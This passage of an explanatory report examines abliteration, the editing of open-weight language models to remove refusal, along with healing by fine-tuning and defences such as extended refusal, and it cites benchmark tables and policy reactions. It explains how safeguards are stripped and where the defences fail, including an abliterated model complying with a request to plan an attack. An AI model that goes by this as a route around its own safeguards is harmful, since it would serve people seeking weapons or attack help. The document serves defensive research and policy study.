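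Capability loss probably deters few people at present, because a careful edit of an ordinary model often lowers its scores by a point or less. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. These figures count listings, not users, and part of the rise may reflect a larger supply of open models. Still, there is no sign in them that lost capability has held people back.

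### How healing changes the cost

A simple calculation shows what a deterrent of this kind depends on. Suppose the edit costs L points on some benchmark and healing would recover a share R of them. Training also takes effort, so let C be the number of points a person would give up to avoid it. Someone who does not heal the model loses L. Someone who does loses C + (1 − R)L. The deterrent is the smaller of the two:

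deterrent = min( L, C + (1 − R)L )

Suppose removing the refusal direction lowers a model's capability by 5 points, fine-tuning recovers 80% of that loss, and the effort of fine-tuning is equivalent to losing 1 point. Fine-tuning then reduces the total penalty from 5 points to 2, made up of 1 point of unrecovered capability and 1 point of effort. For someone who doesn't know how to train a model, the effort might be equivalent to 10 points, which is more than fine-tuning would recover, so the full 5-point loss remains.

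C also falls close to zero once someone else has published a healed model. Labonne published his, so others only had to download them. A deterrent based on the effort of training therefore has to stop nearly everyone, including the few people able and willing to train a healed model and share it.

### Extended refusal

The best-documented attempt to make the edit fail is a defence called extended refusal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three small chat models. The defence was meant to help refusal survive the edit, and the extra damage to capability was a side effect.

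Chat models usually give short, formulaic refusals, often with the same opening words whatever the request. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that this habit concentrates the refusal signal in one place, making it easy to find and edit. They trained the models to give longer refusals that start with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then give an ethical reason. For example, when asked how to fake an email address for a phishing attack, the model explains what email spoofing is before refusing. The training set contained 4,289 refusals of this kind and 5,711 ordinary answers to harmless instructions, included to keep the models useful.

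The researchers then edited both the ordinary and the extended-refusal version of each model and asked each version 550 harmful questions. For each model, they reported the edit that removed the most refusal while leaving more than 70% of the answers coherent.

| Model | Refusal before edit | Refusal after edit | Coherent answers after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit | MMLU loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
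| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5 | 46.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 | 41.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6 | 64.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 | 54.4 | 5.2 |

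The edit cut refusal by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models (70 to 80 in the paper's text) and by 3 to 9 points in the extended-refusal ones. A second automatic judge put refusal in the edited extended-refusal models at 89 to 95%, so the result does not depend on one judge's standards. Before any edit, the extended-refusal models scored only 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on MMLU than the ordinary ones (0.5 to 1.3% in the paper's text), so people who use the model unedited lose little capability.

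Two of the three extended-refusal models lost about 5 MMLU points when their refusal direction was removed, several times as much as their ordinary counterparts. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so losses this large are well above the noise. In Llama-2-7B, about one answer in nine was no longer coherent. The smallest model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5, while the ordinary version's barely changed. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step.

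However, the damage was not consistent. The extended-refusal Qwen2.5-3B lost less on MMLU than the ordinary version, and Llama's perplexity rose by 3.4 with the defence and 4.4 without it.

### Why refusal and general ability might fall together

A short refusal requires little more than a decision before the first word. An extended refusal begins with several sentences of explanation, which take the same knowledge and writing ability as a normal answer, and the model has to keep track of the need to decline afterwards. If the model learns to compute all this together, the direction that the edit removes will be involved in more than refusal.

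In a two-dimensional example, refusal lies along the axis (1, 0) and explanation along (0, 1). In an ordinary model the removed direction might be r = (1, 0), so the edit deletes the whole refusal signal and leaves explanation unchanged. If training has tilted the direction to r = (0.8, 0.6), the edit turns the refusal signal into (0.36, −0.48) and the explanation signal into (−0.48, 0.64). The refusal signal then keeps 36% of its strength along its own axis, while the explanation signal loses 36% along its own.

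The shares that the edit removes, 0.64 of refusal and 0.36 of explanation, are the squares of r's coordinates, so they always add up to one. In this small model, the share of explanation removed therefore equals the share of refusal that remains. The tradeoff is not exact in a real residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions, but the example shows how one change in training could make refusal harder to remove and the edit more harmful to capability.

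When Abu Shairah and colleagues compared all the candidate directions, those that removed more refusal also tended to lower MMLU scores and raise perplexity. Capability loss must follow this pattern to work as a deterrent, so that people who remove more refusal also lose more capability.

Their measurements inside the models are less conclusive. The edit reduced the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt by 26 to 38% in the ordinary models, but only by 10 to 18% in the extended-refusal ones. The researchers think this is why the extended-refusal models still refuse. But after the edit, the two averages were further apart in the ordinary version of Llama-2-7B (83.3) than in the extended-refusal version (61.0), and the ordinary version refused only 21% of the questions. Distance alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses. The researchers also didn't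 measure whether the removed direction overlaps with explanation, so that remains a hypothesis.

The experiment also lacks a control model trained on the same harmful prompts with short refusals, so some of the resistance may come from the additional refusal training rather than from the longer answers.

### Who pays for the damage

The MMLU losses in the table compare each model with its own unedited version. For deterrence, it is better to compare the two edited models, because a person who wants a model without refusals would choose between them. The edited extended-refusal version scores 5.0 points below the edited ordinary version for Llama-2-7B and 5.2 points below for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 0.5 points above for Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-3B, the defence lowers the score by 0.6 points for ordinary users and causes no extra loss for the person who edits the model, so its protection comes from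 the refusals that survive rather than from lost capability.

A defence can also damage a model so much that it is no longer useful. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared their own defence with six others on eight open models and found several cases of this. One defence reduced the harm score of Gemma-2-2B to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 17% of the responses answered the question. Another reduced the score of Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues treat such results as failures, because the harm score is low only because the model has stopped answering properly. Their ranking multiplies safety by response quality and by the share of MMLU accuracy that the model keeps, so a defence cannot rank highly by damaging the model.

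Their objection does not fully apply to the deterrence argument, which requires a model to lose capability only after someone edits it. But a defence that ties refusal to general ability also changes the released model, and all three extended-refusal models lost a little capability before anyone edited them.

### Would healing cancel the deterrent?

Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test their defence against later fine-tuning. It is therefore unknown whether healing would restore the 5 lost MMLU points or how it would affect the surviving refusals. According to the survey in *INSEP*, their evaluation also covered only one kind of weight edit and no competing defence. Brugere and colleagues' comparison does not fill this gap because it did not include extended refusal.

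Critics of the deterrence argument can say that capability loss doesn't protect a model if training can reverse it. A loss of 5 points looks small compared with the damage that brief training repaired in the pruned Llama-2-70B. If extended refusal merely tilts and weakens general features, as in the two-axis example, training may only need to adjust how later layers use them.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal without abliteration. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful material under each of the seven defences. The defended models' harm scores ended between 0.71 and 0.79, against 0.73 for the undefended model, and four of the seven scored worse than it did. The defences therefore gave almost no protection against fine-tuning, although their scores under the most effective weight edit had ranged from 0.004 to 0.70. This suggests that a model that resists abliteration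 will not necessarily resist fine-tuning, but the test covered only one very small model. The training also aimed to produce harmful answers rather than restore lost capability, so the test is weak evidence about healing.

Defenders can answer that most people who strip refusal from open models do not train them. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes automated tools that need no training as the dominant route, and according to the NPR report, one of them can finish in a few minutes. Training takes suitable data, more computing power and some judgement about whether it has worked. A defence that forces people to train would turn away many casual users even if it stopped no expert. How much this helps depends on how many of those users would download a model that an expert has already retrained.

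Healing may also restore the refusal its user wanted to remove, since Glass and colleagues found that general SFT can have this effect. An extended-refusal model still refuses over 90% of harmful questions after its refusal direction is removed, and ordinary training might raise its MMLU score without removing this protection.

Refusal that survives is therefore the more promising half of the defence. Measuring only capability or only refusal after further training could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the defence.

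*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that people will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the model's answers to harmful requests deceptive once they do. The capability loss then falls on one kind of use instead of on general ability. A benchmark such as MMLU might show no loss, and healing data chosen to raise general scores would be unlikely to correct the false answers.

### Edited models as a service

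Since the end of August 2026, people have been able to use a large edited model without editing, healing or downloading anything. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on 31 August the Palo Alto startup Abliteration.ai launched a model it had made from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company, founded in 2025, advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing AI agents. A spokesperson said its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

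The company's website says that the strengths of the original model "carry over unchanged", which would mean the edit did not reduce its capability. Wright's article gives no benchmark scores to support this claim, and the company, as the seller, has an interest in making it. Even if the edit did reduce capability, the company hosts the model, so it pays for any repair once and each customer's share of the cost is small.

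When a model is hosted rather than downloaded, a company can see requests and turn customers away. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, says that Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce attackers' behaviour quickly. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. Some security firms find such models useful for testing, while others would rather fine-tune existing ones.

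### What lawmakers and researchers propose

In late April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee tried abliterated models at a closed briefing in Washington. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, helped to organise it. According to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, which relays Politico's account, the presenters asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public event. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one complied, but the reports do not cover whether its answers were correct, and so whether abliteration had reduced any relevant ability.

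Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that "guardrails need to be attached" and that Congress and the executive branch should work with the industry, according to Axios, cited in Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Representative Andy Ogles was alarmed at how easily people can obtain such models. At a hearing on 4 June, he said that the committee had opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). He also welcomed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to frontier models.

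Wright reports that the version of that framework the administration introduced in August exempts all open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

Researchers have suggested measures at several stages, which WXXI News summarises, partly from the International AI Safety Report. Developers could evaluate a model's potential for harm before release. For an open model, this evaluation would be more realistic if it included edited and healed versions, since people will probably use both. Hosting platforms could restrict access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Developers could also filter material about biological weapons out of the training data, which early research suggests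 can reduce harmful answers.

Filtering training data deliberately causes a narrow capability loss before a model is released. This loss does not depend on refusal, so removing refusal would not bring the missing knowledge back. Healing would also be harder than after an edit, because training would have to teach the model the knowledge instead of restoring access to something it had already learned. The drawback is that the same knowledge can be useful in medicine and research. The International AI Safety Report warns that features useful in those fields can also do harm.

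Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, opposes restrictions on principle. He regards AI models as tools, and he objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He argues that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would entrench their power permanently. He is working to keep his software available even if hosting platforms remove abliterated models.
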